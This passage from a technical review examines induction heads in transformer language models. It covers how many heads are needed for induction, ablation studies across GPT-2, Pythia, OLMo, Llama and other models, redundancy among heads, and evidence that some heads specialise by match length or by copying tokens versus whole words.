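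Once a previous-token head works, it may also be easier for several later heads to become induction heads. This is an inference from *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), which trained three-layer models with one head per layer, where any two of the three heads could form an induction circuit. The random starting weights determined which circuit formed. The two circuits that use the first head as their previous-token head appeared to help each other, while the third, which uses the middle head for that role, competed with both.

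### Varying the number of heads

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 varied the number of heads, though mostly on tasks other than induction. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that adding heads consistently lowered the final loss on two artificial tasks. On one task, a model with 128 one-dimensional heads still learned quickly. They suggest that each head searches for the right pattern independently, so more heads give more chances of finding it. They also caution that induction heads may behave differently, because induction heads attend according to content, while the tasks in the study depend on fixed positions.

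The benefit of adding heads can level off early. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), models with several heads beat a model with one, but the exact number made little difference. This resembles the result with Head 3 and a single companion. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) compared models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 heads and found that the single-head model improved in distinct jumps, while the others improved smoothly. In a four-head model, two heads performed one role and the other two performed another, so each role was duplicated.

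Extra components do not always help. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a small model to 19 quantities, three of which make up the induction circuit. Training only those three produced the circuit as fast as training all 19, or slightly faster. Redundant heads can even do harm. Sagitova and colleagues point out that ordinary attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with no useful token to attend to still attends to something and adds noise.

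Whether heads specialise also depends on the amount of training data and on regularisation, a penalty on large weights. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a solvable model in which heads take on distinct roles only above a certain amount of data. With little data and a weak penalty, the heads still differ, but only because each has fitted different noise in the sample. Two heads with different attention patterns may therefore have the same function.

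### What carries over to language models

A weak head can do well on the matching task because the right label competes with only one other. If a head raises the right label's logit by 2 while the other stays at 0, the right label has a probability of 88 per cent. With 49,999 alternatives at 0, as in the vocabulary of a language model, the same head gives it a probability of 0.015 per cent. A head that looks fairly capable in the small model could therefore be almost useless alone in a large one, and the figures of 65, 75 and 98 per cent should not be expected to transfer. The sequences also have a fixed length of five, with labels always in the same two places, and induction is the only way to solve the task reliably.

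Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, again used two layers of eight heads, but with 12,800 characters and labels that stayed the same throughout training. With this modest change to the task, the models first learned induction and later replaced it with a strategy that relies partly on memorised labels. The second-layer heads changed little, while the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

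In the trained models, the second-layer heads looked alike on average but could differ widely on a single sequence. Sharpening one head's attention improved that head's performance by itself but often made the whole model worse. The researchers contrast this with the heads studied in 2024, whose effects were additive, and call their evidence preliminary. The result shows that additivity is not a general property of this architecture, but it does not overturn the earlier result, because these heads no longer performed induction in the strict sense.

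Evidence from language models is mixed on whether larger models learn induction sooner. Baherwani and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random initialisations of each size, and found that larger models learned to continue a repeated sequence earlier on average. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that batch size and context length predict when induction heads form, regardless of model size. The first study measured correct predictions, while the second measured the formation of heads. Larger models also differ in depth and width, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of heads. The evidence that spare heads speed up induction therefore comes mainly from the small models.

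The role of chance carries over better to language models. *What Survives the Reset* trained a language model with 144 heads three times from different random seeds. Twelve heads passed its threshold for induction, each in only one run, for an average of four per run. When all three runs began from the same weights, already trained on English, four heads passed in at least one run, and three of those passed in every run. The starting weights strongly affect which heads perform induction, as the race account would predict, but several heads perform it in either case.

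The set of heads that perform induction can also change within a single training run, which the small models gave little reason to expect. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three language models with about a billion parameters and found that induction appeared early in all of them. Which heads performed it then changed substantially, and some dominant heads lost the induction pattern altogether. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports one such change in the Pythia models, where some induction heads later become function-vector heads, which represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. A count of induction heads early in training may therefore include heads that later take on another function.

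## Removing groups of heads from pretrained language models

Studies that remove groups of heads from models trained on ordinary text have produced seemingly contradictory results. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that GPT-2-medium kept 95 per cent of its induction performance without its five strongest induction heads. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found that removing just two heads from Pythia 160M reduced its performance by 99 per cent. Much of the gap arises because the two studies gave the models different texts and scored them differently.

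### Thirty heads in GPT-2 small

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, each prompt is a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of the block. With $\bar{\ell}_{\text{first}}$ and $\bar{\ell}_{\text{repeat}}$ as the average losses on the two blocks, the induction gain introduced earlier is

$$G = \bar{\ell}_{\text{first}} - \bar{\ell}_{\text{repeat}}$$ In the intact GPT-2 small the two averages are 12.61 and 0.21 nats, for a gain of 12.40. Without the five heads that have the highest induction scores, they are 12.51 and 7.65. The gain is then 4.86, so the removal destroyed $1 - 4.86/12.40$, or 60.8 per cent.

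The study also removed a much larger group, which it found from the weights alone. It computed composition scores for every pair of heads in different layers, kept the links that were unusually strong for heads that far apart, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the heads into communities with many internal links. One community contained 30 of the model's 144 heads, including all five top induction heads and L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4), a previous-token head that has the strongest K-composition link to each of the five.

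The study used mean ablation for all removals, averaging over every position and prompt. For comparison, it removed five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

| Heads removed | Number | Gain destroyed (%) | Random sets, median (%) | Random sets, highest (%) | Added loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five induction heads | 5 | 60.8 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.09 |
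| L4H11 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| The other 24 in the community | 24 | 13.5 | 5.6 | 36.1 | 0.21 |
| The community without the top five | 25 | 72.9 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 0.31 |
| The whole community | 30 | 94.7 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 0.51 |

The top five heads are clearly important, since they make up only 3.5 per cent of the model's heads and removing them eliminates far more of the gain than removing any random five. But 39 per cent of the gain remains without them, and removing the other 25 while keeping those five reduces the gain even more.

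The surviving 39 per cent could reflect different patterns of performance. The model may have had a loss of 7.65 nats on every token in the second block, giving each right token a probability of about 1 in 2,100. It could also have reached the same average by copying about 40 per cent of the tokens as well as before and failing completely on the rest. The study reports only averages, so it doesn't show which happened.

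### What the parts add up to

The five rows of the table overlap, which makes it possible to compare joint removals with the sum of separate ones:

| Sets removed together | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H11 and the other 24 | 15.4 | 72.9 | +57.5 |
| The top five and the remaining 25 | 133.7 | 94.7 | −39.0 |
| The top five, L4H11 and the other 24 | 76.2 | 94.7 | +18.5 |

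The study reports that removing the whole community of heads does far more damage than removing its parts separately does in total, which is a sign of redundancy. This holds when the community is divided into three parts, but not when it is divided into two. The surplus of 18.5 points is what remains after a large surplus and a large shortfall partly cancel.

The surplus of 57.5 points is the clearest sign of redundancy. Removing L4H11 causes a drop of only 1.9 points while the other 24 heads are in place, but a further drop of 59.4 points once they are gone, so some of the 24 must be able to make up for its absence. Since L4H11 is a previous-token head, the redundancy probably lies in the first step of induction. The substitutes could be other previous-token heads or part of the alternative route through positions that Olsson and colleagues reported in GPT-2.

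It is unclear whether these substitutes were already active or changed their output after the removal (self-repair), because the study did not freeze any heads. Removing heads one at a time would not have identified the substitutes reliably. Gong and colleagues ranked heads in GPT-2 small by how much removing each one damaged performance on the "Mary and John" task. A known backup ranked above another head only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

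The shortfall of 39 points has a different explanation, which is that some of the 25 heads must work through the top five, or the other way round, as in a chain. If both sets of heads only added to the logit of the right token, removing them together would do at least as much damage to the loss as the separate removals do in total, as in the earlier example with three heads. The size of the shortfall means little, because the joint effect can hardly exceed 100 per cent, so a sum of 133.7 made about 34 of the 39 points unavoidable.

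So GPT-2 small appears to have both arrangements, with substitutes for L4H11 and a chain from the earlier heads to the induction heads. We can't tell from these numbers how many heads perform the last step. The scores form a continuum, so the cutoff at five is arbitrary, and the heads ranked sixth to fifteenth may well be induction heads too. If several of them are among the other 24, they could account for much of the gain that remains without the top five. Removing the top ten or twenty would have tested this. The figure of 94.7 per cent isn't evidence for thirty parallel induction heads either, since the community includes heads that only supply input to the others, and removing a smaller subset might do as much damage.

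Neurons in the MLPs also contribute to induction. The study removed the 1,000 MLP neurons (2.7 per cent of all neurons) whose outputs were most strongly linked to the five induction heads. This eliminated 19.5 per cent of the gain, compared with 0.1 per cent for random neurons in the same layers. Removing only the top 100 eliminated 0.6 per cent, so the contribution is spread across many neurons.

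### Does induction spread out as models grow?

The study repeated the test in five other models. The last two columns give the median damage from removing random sets of heads as large as the community. The sets in the first of these columns have the same number of heads per layer as the community, and those in the second are drawn only from outside it. All effects are percentages of the gain.

| Model | Heads in model | Heads in community | Top five removed | Community without its top-five members | Whole community | Random, same layers | Random, outside community |
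|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 30 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2-medium | 384 | 47 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2-large | 720 | 184 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 144 | 32 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160m | 144 | 25 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 443 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

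Within the GPT-2 family, the effect of removing the top five heads falls from 60.8 to 4.7 and then 3.6 per cent. The paper attributes the two low figures to extreme compensation by other heads. An equally plausible explanation is that larger models have more induction heads, so the top five are a smaller share of them. Five heads are 3.5 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 small but 0.7 per cent of those in GPT-2 large.

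Size alone does not explain the drop. Pythia-2.8B is several times larger than GPT-2-large and has more heads, yet its top five heads account for 41.3 per cent of the gain. The comparison covers three models from one family and two from another, so the safest conclusion is that the top five heads account for less of the gain in the larger models of each family, and that the size of the drop depends strongly on the family.

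In GPT-2-medium, removing the top five heads raises the loss on the second block from 0.20 to 0.62 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the right token from 82 to 54 per cent. A user would notice that difference. It is only 4.7 per cent of the gain because the gain also includes the much larger rise from the near-zero probabilities of the first block to 54 per cent.

The controls limit what the other rows can show. In GPT-Neo, removing 32 random heads from outside the community destroys 63.5 per cent of the gain, and removing the matched sets destroys 97.1 per cent. The paper therefore treats this model as a warning rather than as evidence. In GPT-2-large, the community is a quarter of all heads, and removing it adds 4.8 nats to the loss on ordinary text. The figure of 108.5 per cent means the model predicted the repeated block worse than the first one, which suggests general damage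 as well as a loss of copying.

In Pythia-2.8B, only the control from outside the community is informative, because the other control overlaps with the community. Induction evidently needs little from the heads outside, but the community contains 43 per cent of the model's heads, so this result does not locate induction very precisely.

The clustering can also miss important heads. In Pythia-160m, the community contained only three of the top five heads. Removing these three destroyed 18.5 per cent of the gain, compared with 60.0 per cent for all five. Removing the whole community even did slightly less damage than removing all of it except those three. About half of this difference came from a higher loss on the first block, which widens the gap between the blocks without improving copying.

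Outside the small model, the result is clearest in GPT-2-medium. Removing the community, which contains an eighth of the heads, eliminates 93.4 per cent of the gain, while removing random sets of the same size eliminates 2 per cent.

### Circuits of three to eleven heads

Xu, who is not part of the group behind the key-shifting experiments described earlier, reaches a more compact answer with a different procedure. The texts are 256 tokens long and have the form "filler A B filler A", where A and B are random tokens. The model gets a point only if B is its most likely next token. Xu chooses heads by their selectivity, the ratio of the attention a head gives B to the attention it gives an average position. A threshold of 50 selects heads that give B at least about a fifth of their attention. Xu then zero-ablates all the selected heads together.

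These are the accuracies in per cent. OLMo 1B and OLMoE are open models. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its MLP parameters for each token.

| Model | Heads removed | Intact | After removal | After removing random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style model, 124M | 6 | 16.1 | 0.85 | 10.6 |
| Pythia 160M | 2 | 4.7 | 0.05 | not given |
| Pythia 410M | 11 | 3.7 | 0.0 | not given |
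| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05 | 0.25 | 4.40 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80 | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The first heads removed from Pythia 410M were the six whose outputs varied most with the content of the text during training. Most of these attended to the current or previous token, and removing all six lowered accuracy by 43 per cent. Removing three heads chosen for their induction pattern lowered it by 77 per cent. Xu then screened all 384 heads and found eight with a selectivity of at least 100 and eleven with at least 50. Removing the eight left 0.10 per cent accuracy, and removing the eleven left none. The increase from 43 to 77 to 100 per cent therefore reflects better targeting as well as larger sets, since the second set was smaller than the first.

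Removing only L11H14, one of the eleven heads, halved accuracy. This head attends mostly to the first token of the text, as is common in larger models, and induction is only its second pattern. A search that gave each head a single label would have classified it under another function.

Xu concludes that induction in Pythia 410M is spread over more heads than in the 124M model, and that each head is less selective. That may be right, but three heads already account for three quarters of the accuracy. The intact model got about 74 of the 2,000 test texts right. Removing the three successive sets of heads reduced that to 42, 17 and 0, so the difference between a circuit of three heads and one of eleven is a difference of 17 texts.

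The size of a circuit also depends on the selectivity threshold. Xu took the threshold of 50 from the Pythia 410M experiment, where accuracy reached zero at that value, and applied it to the other models. In Pythia 1B, thresholds of 50, 30 and 10 select 3, 6 and 11 heads, and only removing all 11 brings accuracy to zero. In OLMo 1B, removing the two heads with a selectivity above 100 lowers accuracy as much as removing any larger set, down to a threshold of 10.

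Across these models, the number of induction heads does not rise with the number of parameters. However, a model with more parameters can have fewer heads in total. Pythia 1B has 128 heads, while the smaller Pythia 410M has 384 narrower ones, so comparisons between models can easily confuse parameter count with head count.

The random controls are uneven too. In OLMoE, removing random heads from the same layers reduced accuracy from 4.80 to 1.30 per cent, so most of the damage was not specific to the induction heads. In Pythia 1B, removing one random set of eleven heads raised accuracy from 4 to 36 per cent. With eight other random sets, accuracy averaged 8 per cent and ranged from 0.65 to 28.3. Xu could not find a consistent mechanism for this, but the increase to 36 per cent shows that the intact model's accuracy greatly understates its ability to copy.

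Both studies suggest that more than one head can perform the earlier step of the circuit in pretrained models. In the 124M model, removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered accuracy by at most 1 point, while removing any one of three induction heads lowered it by 5 to 10 points. But when Xu removed all the strongly selective previous-token heads, eight or nine per model, accuracy fell to zero in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and to 0.30 per cent in OLMoE. Similarly, removing L4H11 from GPT-2 small had little effect by itself but a large effect once other heads in its community had been removed.

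Xu also found a surplus of this kind within a single layer. A model with 51 million parameters learned to repeat a code word given earlier in a story. Removing each of the four important first-layer heads on its own lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 points, while removing all four together lowered it by 69 points, nearly twice the sum. Heads in the same layer cannot react to one another, so at least some of the spare capacity must have been active already or have come from later layers. The task is a form of retrieval, not pure induction, and copies of the model trained from other random seeds relied on different heads.

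### The same heads under two measures

Both studies tested Pythia 160M. Xu removed L5H0 and L8H2, which lowered accuracy from 4.7 to 0.05 per cent. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* ranks both heads among its top five, but removing all five destroyed only 60 per cent of the gain. How much these heads contribute therefore seems to depend on the measure used.

The scoring explains part of this. Pythia 160M has an average loss of 24.55 nats on the first block of random tokens, while guessing evenly across its vocabulary would give about 10.8. On the repeated block, the loss is 7.33 nats in the intact model and 17.34 without the top five heads, which is again worse than guessing. The gain is still about 40 per cent of its original size, because the first-block loss remains near 24. A model can therefore keep a large share of its induction gain while scoring zero on a test of accuracy.

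The choice of texts also affects accuracy. In a repeated block, the match grows longer with every token, so heads can use several preceding tokens to find the right place. The Redwood experiments showed that induction heads respond to these longer matches. In Xu's texts, only the token A repeats, which probably explains why accuracy was so low even in the intact models.

A weak signal makes each head look more important. Suppose three heads add 4, 4 and 3 to the logit of B, and the strongest competitor has a logit of 10. B wins by 1, so removing any of the three heads makes the answer wrong. If a longer match doubles what each head adds, B has a logit of 22 and still wins after any one head is removed, even though the number of heads is the same. A test that models barely pass therefore tends to hide redundancy, while a long repeated block can make important heads look dispensable.

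The rules for choosing heads bias the results in the same direction. Taking five heads from every model ignores how many induction heads each model has. Xu instead set the threshold at the point where accuracy had disappeared in one model, so the chosen heads are likely to look sufficient to explain that accuracy. Xu also used zero ablation, which can do more damage than mean ablation.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A few heads can supply most of what a model needs to get a difficult case right, while others contribute enough for the model to keep copying when the context makes it easy. But neither study tested this by removing the same heads and measuring both scores on both kinds of text.

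### What attention scores miss

A high induction score identifies likely members of the circuit, but heads without the induction pattern can matter too. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped heads if the same texts made their attention more focused, regardless of what they attended to. In OLMo 1B, one group consisted of five first-layer heads that attend to the current token. Removing them raised the loss on the induction texts from 9.47 to 11.33 nats, slightly more than removing all 16 heads in that layer did.

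This fits the finding that first-layer heads supply induction heads with extra copies of the current token. But the evidence is weak in this model. Removing random sets of five heads from the same layer raised the loss by 0.60 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 0.69, so the group's effect was less than two standard deviations above that average. OLMo 1B also barely performs the task. Even intact, its loss is higher than the 9.20 it would get by guessing evenly among the roughly 9,900 tokens used in the test.

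A head can also have a clear attention pattern without a measurable function. Xu found that at one point in the training of one model, previous-token heads already had their pattern, but removing them did no specific damage.

Induction heads also do not matter for every task that involves copying. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports that removing the heads most selective for induction changed accuracy on sentences like the "Mary and John" example by only 1 to 3 points in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 82 points in Pythia 1B but raised it in the other two models. The small effect of removing induction heads suggests that doing so does not simply break the model. It also means that a group of heads identified with one kind of copying does not account for copying in general.

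### Removing heads in order of score

One way round the arbitrary choice of a top five is to remove heads progressively. Bajaj and colleagues did this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, starting with the highest induction score and continuing to 300 heads. Each prompt listed 500 common words in random order and then repeated the word near the middle. They measured the probability of the word that had followed it, averaged over 5,000 orders. For the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, it changed as follows, in per cent:

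| Heads removed | Gemma, by score | Gemma, random | Qwen, by score | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.13 | 7.13 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| 5 | 5.98 | 8.42 | 0.078 | 0.155 |
| 10 | 5.91 | 9.61 | 0.039 | 0.162 |
| 20 | 5.29 | 4.80 | 0.029 | 0.130 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 2.16 | 0.031 | 0.304 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 3.68 | 0.009 | 0.408 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.034 | 0.274 |

The decline was abrupt in Gemma, although the paper describes it as relatively gradual. Removing the top 20 heads had less effect than removing 20 random ones, but removing the next ten as well almost eliminated the behaviour. Perhaps many other heads could substitute for the first 20, and too few were left once the next ten were gone. Or one or two essential heads may have ranked between 21st and 30th. Removing only those ten would have distinguished the two explanations.

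In Qwen, by contrast, removing the first five heads cut the probability by more than half. But the intact Qwen and Llama base models were both already below 0.2 per cent, the probability expected from an even choice among the 500 words. In Llama, the probability started at 0.10 per cent and hardly changed however many induction heads were removed. Removing random heads raised it to as much as 0.93 per cent, so some heads in the intact model appear to suppress copying, as in Pythia 1B.

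The ranking of heads by induction score may be unreliable. Bajaj and colleagues report an average induction score of 0.34 across the heads of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that only about 3 per cent of the heads in the closely related Llama 3 8B scored 0.3 or more. The two definitions of the score are very similar, so these figures are hard to reconcile. If the ranking only roughly separates induction heads from other heads, the damage from removing heads will appear to build up over many more of them than are really involved.

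Repeating lists of 14 letters gives a stronger signal, because the intact models did it almost perfectly. The instruction-tuned Llama continued in the right order 28 per cent of the time after 50 induction heads were removed, compared with 90 per cent after 50 random heads were removed. The instruction-tuned Qwen still scored 91 per cent without its top 25 induction heads but zero without its top 50, while removing 50 random heads left its score perfect. Removing 100 random heads also reduced its score to zero, so removals of that size cannot distinguish a loss of induction from general damage.

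Bajaj and colleagues found that removing heads from only the upper or lower half of the layers did less harm than removing the same number from the whole model. This supports their view that the relevant heads are spread across the layers, but it doesn't show whether those heads perform the same step.

### Few-shot learning is a different measure

Earlier studies of large models mostly examined whether induction heads help with few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Crosbie and Shutova removed either the 1 per cent or the 3 per cent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B, which is about 10 or 31 heads in Llama and 23 or 69 in InternLM2. They removed the heads by mean ablation and, as a control, did the same to randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

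In one of their tasks, the prompt labels letter sequences such as "X H X H" with "Foo" if they repeat and "Bar" if they do not. With ten examples, the models reached these accuracies in per cent, where guessing would give 50:

| Model | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% | Top 3% removed | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| InternLM2-20B | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |

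In Llama, about ten heads account for roughly three quarters of the improvement over guessing. InternLM2 loses less than half of its improvement, even with 69 heads removed. But on a harder task with four labels, removing the same heads lowers its accuracy from 77.3 to 41.3 per cent, so the task affects how much the model appears to depend on these heads.

Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. In Llama this did nearly as much damage as removing the heads. In InternLM2 it did more damage than removing them, and accuracy on the letter task fell to 61.2 per cent at the 3 per cent level. This is good evidence that the heads contribute through their induction pattern, and that a head attending to the wrong place can reduce accuracy more than removing the head does.

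Still, literal induction cannot solve this task. The last token before the answer is a colon, and earlier colons were followed by "Foo" about as often as by "Bar". The model has to compare the new sequence with earlier ones to find which it resembles, so a drop in accuracy may reflect the loss of that comparison as well as of copying. Crosbie and Shutova also point out that removing heads cannot show whether those heads are the only mechanism involved.

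*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning (2025)* used similar tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer version of the same model. Removing the top induction head made almost no difference, and removing the top three improved performance on the letter tasks. Since removing ten heads from Llama 3 8B harmed performance, these results again suggest that spare capacity hides the effect of small removals, though the two studies differ in model version and set-up.

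The number of heads that matter also varies between model families on other copying tasks. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) studied heads that copy numbers from a model's written reasoning into its final answer. In Llama, these heads were in a narrow band of layers. In Qwen, performance broke down only after about 14 or 15 heads were removed. In Gemma, zero-ablating a single head lowered performance by 19.4 points, but under mean ablation the important heads mattered mainly as a group. The choice of ablation method can therefore change whether one head appears to dominate.

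How a model acquires its layers may matter as much as its size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary dense model of 3 billion parameters to two alternatives of the same effective depth. One began training with few layers and gained more by duplicating existing ones. The other passed the text through the same block of layers several times. Most of the strong induction heads in the grown model came from heads that had the induction pattern before duplication, so copying layers had spread induction heads through the model.

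When Kapl and colleagues removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot performance fell more in both alternatives than in the ordinary model, and their loss on later tokens rose more. The grown model therefore relied on these heads more heavily than a model of the same depth whose layers were all trained from the start, and having copies of them in many layers did not protect it when they were removed as a group.

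## Whether the several induction heads do the same job

Two heads with the same induction score may be able to replace each other on any text, or each may handle texts that the other handles badly. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that GPT-2 small keeps about 39 per cent of its induction gain without its five strongest induction heads, which fits either possibility. To find out which is true, researchers have to remove a head and test the model on several kinds of text.

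Suppose a model has two induction heads. A head that works on a given text adds 15 to the logit of the right token, while 50,000 other tokens stay at 0. Spares both work on everything. Specialists both work on repeated random tokens, but only one of them works on computer code and only the other on prose. The right token then has these probabilities:

| Heads in place | Random repeats | Code | Prose |
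|---|---|---|---|
| Two spares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One spare | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Both specialists | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Only the prose specialist | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

On random repeats, the two models give the same results before and after the removal. The difference appears only in code, and an average over mixed text could hide it if little of that text were code.

A good case that induction heads specialize needs one head whose removal harms translation but not copying, and another whose removal harms copying but not translation. With only the first result, translation may simply be the more fragile task. The second result rules out that explanation. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. A difference in where two heads attend is weaker evidence, since they may still copy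 the same token.

### Choosing among several successors

After "A B … A C … A", an induction head could attend to B, to C or to both. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, examined which of these happens in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model. They compared every other head's attention pattern with that of head 4 in layer 15, a clear induction head, and found a cluster of induction heads in the same layer.

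They then gave the model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. Four of the heads spread their attention over the repetitions in different ways:

- Head 1 attended mostly to the most recent repetition.
- Head 4 attended about equally to all of them.
- Head 6 preferred the first.
- Head 7 resembled head 4, but also attended to the tokens around the successor.

On this text the heads could still be redundant, because the same token comes next in every repetition. Their differences would matter in a text such as "A B … A B … A C … A", where head 1 should favour C, head 6 should favour B, and head 4 should favour B by about two to one.

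When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the third repetition, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. In another test, they made three scrambled versions of the phrase and presented each three times in a mixed order. Most heads attended more to successors from earlier copies of the same version. Head 7 at first attended evenly to all versions and only later focused on copies of the matching version. These results are attention patterns on variants of one phrase. Without tests that remove heads, they show that the heads behave differently but not that the model needs each of them.

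In a larger study, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) used sequences built from the same tokens in several fixed orders. If the orders include "b c a" and "c b a", the token after c depends on which order the text is following. The researchers picked out induction heads with the usual score on random tokens repeated twice, then checked which of them attended to the right successor. Some heads in later layers learned to do so as the sequence went on, but heads in earlier layers did not.

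The same difference appeared in English. One prompt mentions the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, and ends with the writer realising, after seeing the Alamo, how much they liked "San". Head 3 in layer 19 attended more to "Antonio", while head 3 in layer 2 attended about equally to both names. The words just before the last "San" match neither earlier place, so a longer literal match could not explain the preference for "Antonio". The result held on average over 16 such sentences, each with the two options in both orders.

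Saanum and colleagues also removed all the induction heads at once. Accuracy on the artificial sequences fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and fell sharply in the 3-billion-parameter model. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect. But the induction heads they removed included the context-sensitive ones, so the experiment does not show whether those could do the task alone.

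A further experiment suggests that the heads differ partly because they receive different information. When the researchers removed a previous-token head in layer 13, an induction head in layer 14 still attended mainly to successors of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the right one. Some other component must have supplied enough information to find successors, much as other heads in GPT-2 small can compensate for the loss of its strongest previous-token head. An induction head in layer 2 may be insensitive to context because it has very few earlier heads to draw on.

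### How long a match a head needs

GPT-2 small allows a cleaner comparison, because two of its induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5, are in the same layer and read the same residual stream. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) asked why the model has both. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's output into simpler features. The features most closely tied to head 5.1 tended to respond when at least two tokens in a row had repeated, as in "A B C … A B".

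They checked this without the autoencoder by measuring induction scores on random tokens with matches of different lengths. With a one-token match, head 5.1 scored below 0.3 and head 5.5 about 0.7. With longer matches, head 5.1's score rose above 0.7 and head 5.5's rose somewhat.

They then took real examples of longer matches from the kind of text the model had trained on and replaced the earlier A with a random token. This changed "A B C … A B" to "X B C … A B", so only B still matched. Head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

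Head 5.5 attends to the right token after both short and long matches, so it could do much of what head 5.1 does. Head 5.1 could not replace head 5.5 when only one token matches, but it should be useful when a one-token match is ambiguous, as in the earlier example "x A B y A C x A". Removing head 5.1 should therefore do the most harm in texts where short and long matches point to different tokens.

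The standard test barely shows this difference. It uses a block of 128 random tokens followed by a copy of that block. The induction score is an average over 127 positions, and at 126 of them at least two tokens in a row match. Head 5.1 looks so typical on this test that *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses it to illustrate what an induction head is.

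Match length also affects how many heads a removal study will find. A head like 5.1 would contribute little on Xu's texts, which repeat only one token, but a great deal on a repeated block. This may partly explain why Xu found small circuits and studies using repeated blocks found large ones.

This division of labour is not universal. In the two-layer model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied, both induction heads used longer matches. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, surveyed all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B and found 107 that clearly favoured earlier places where a single token matched. With longer matches, this preference grew at least 1.5 times stronger in 101 of the heads, stayed flat in five and weakened in one. The 107 heads show no sign of forming two separate groups, though the survey may have missed heads that need a two-token match,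 since it began with heads that respond to one-token matches.

Oskin also studied heads in the middle and late layers that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current word. Only about half the time was this the occurrence given by the rule "take the longest literal match". When the heads attended to a different occurrence and were right, that occurrence usually shared no preceding token with the current one. As in the San Antonio example, some heads seem to use more of the context than the immediately preceding tokens.

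### Copying tokens and copying words

The best evidence that induction heads specialize comes from Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), who removed two groups of heads and tested each removal on several tasks. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, they proposed that models copy text by two routes. Token induction heads copy the next token, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even if the word spans several tokens.

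To find the two groups, they measured what each head's output could do when they transplanted it:

1. They wrote a prompt in which a string of random tokens appears twice. In the first half, a word of several tokens follows the string, such as "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The second half stops after "w".
2. They replaced everything in the first half with other tokens, so that the model had nothing to copy.
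3. They ran the model on the altered prompt but gave one head the output it had produced on the original, at the position just before the second "w".
4. They measured how much this raised the probability of "ax".

A head that makes "ax" more likely before the earlier piece "w" has appeared is probably copying the whole word. For token copying, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the very next one. Few heads ranked high on both scores. The two groups of heads also attended to different places. Just before a second "windowpane", token heads in Llama-2-7b attended to "window" in the first one, while concept heads attended to its final piece, "ane".

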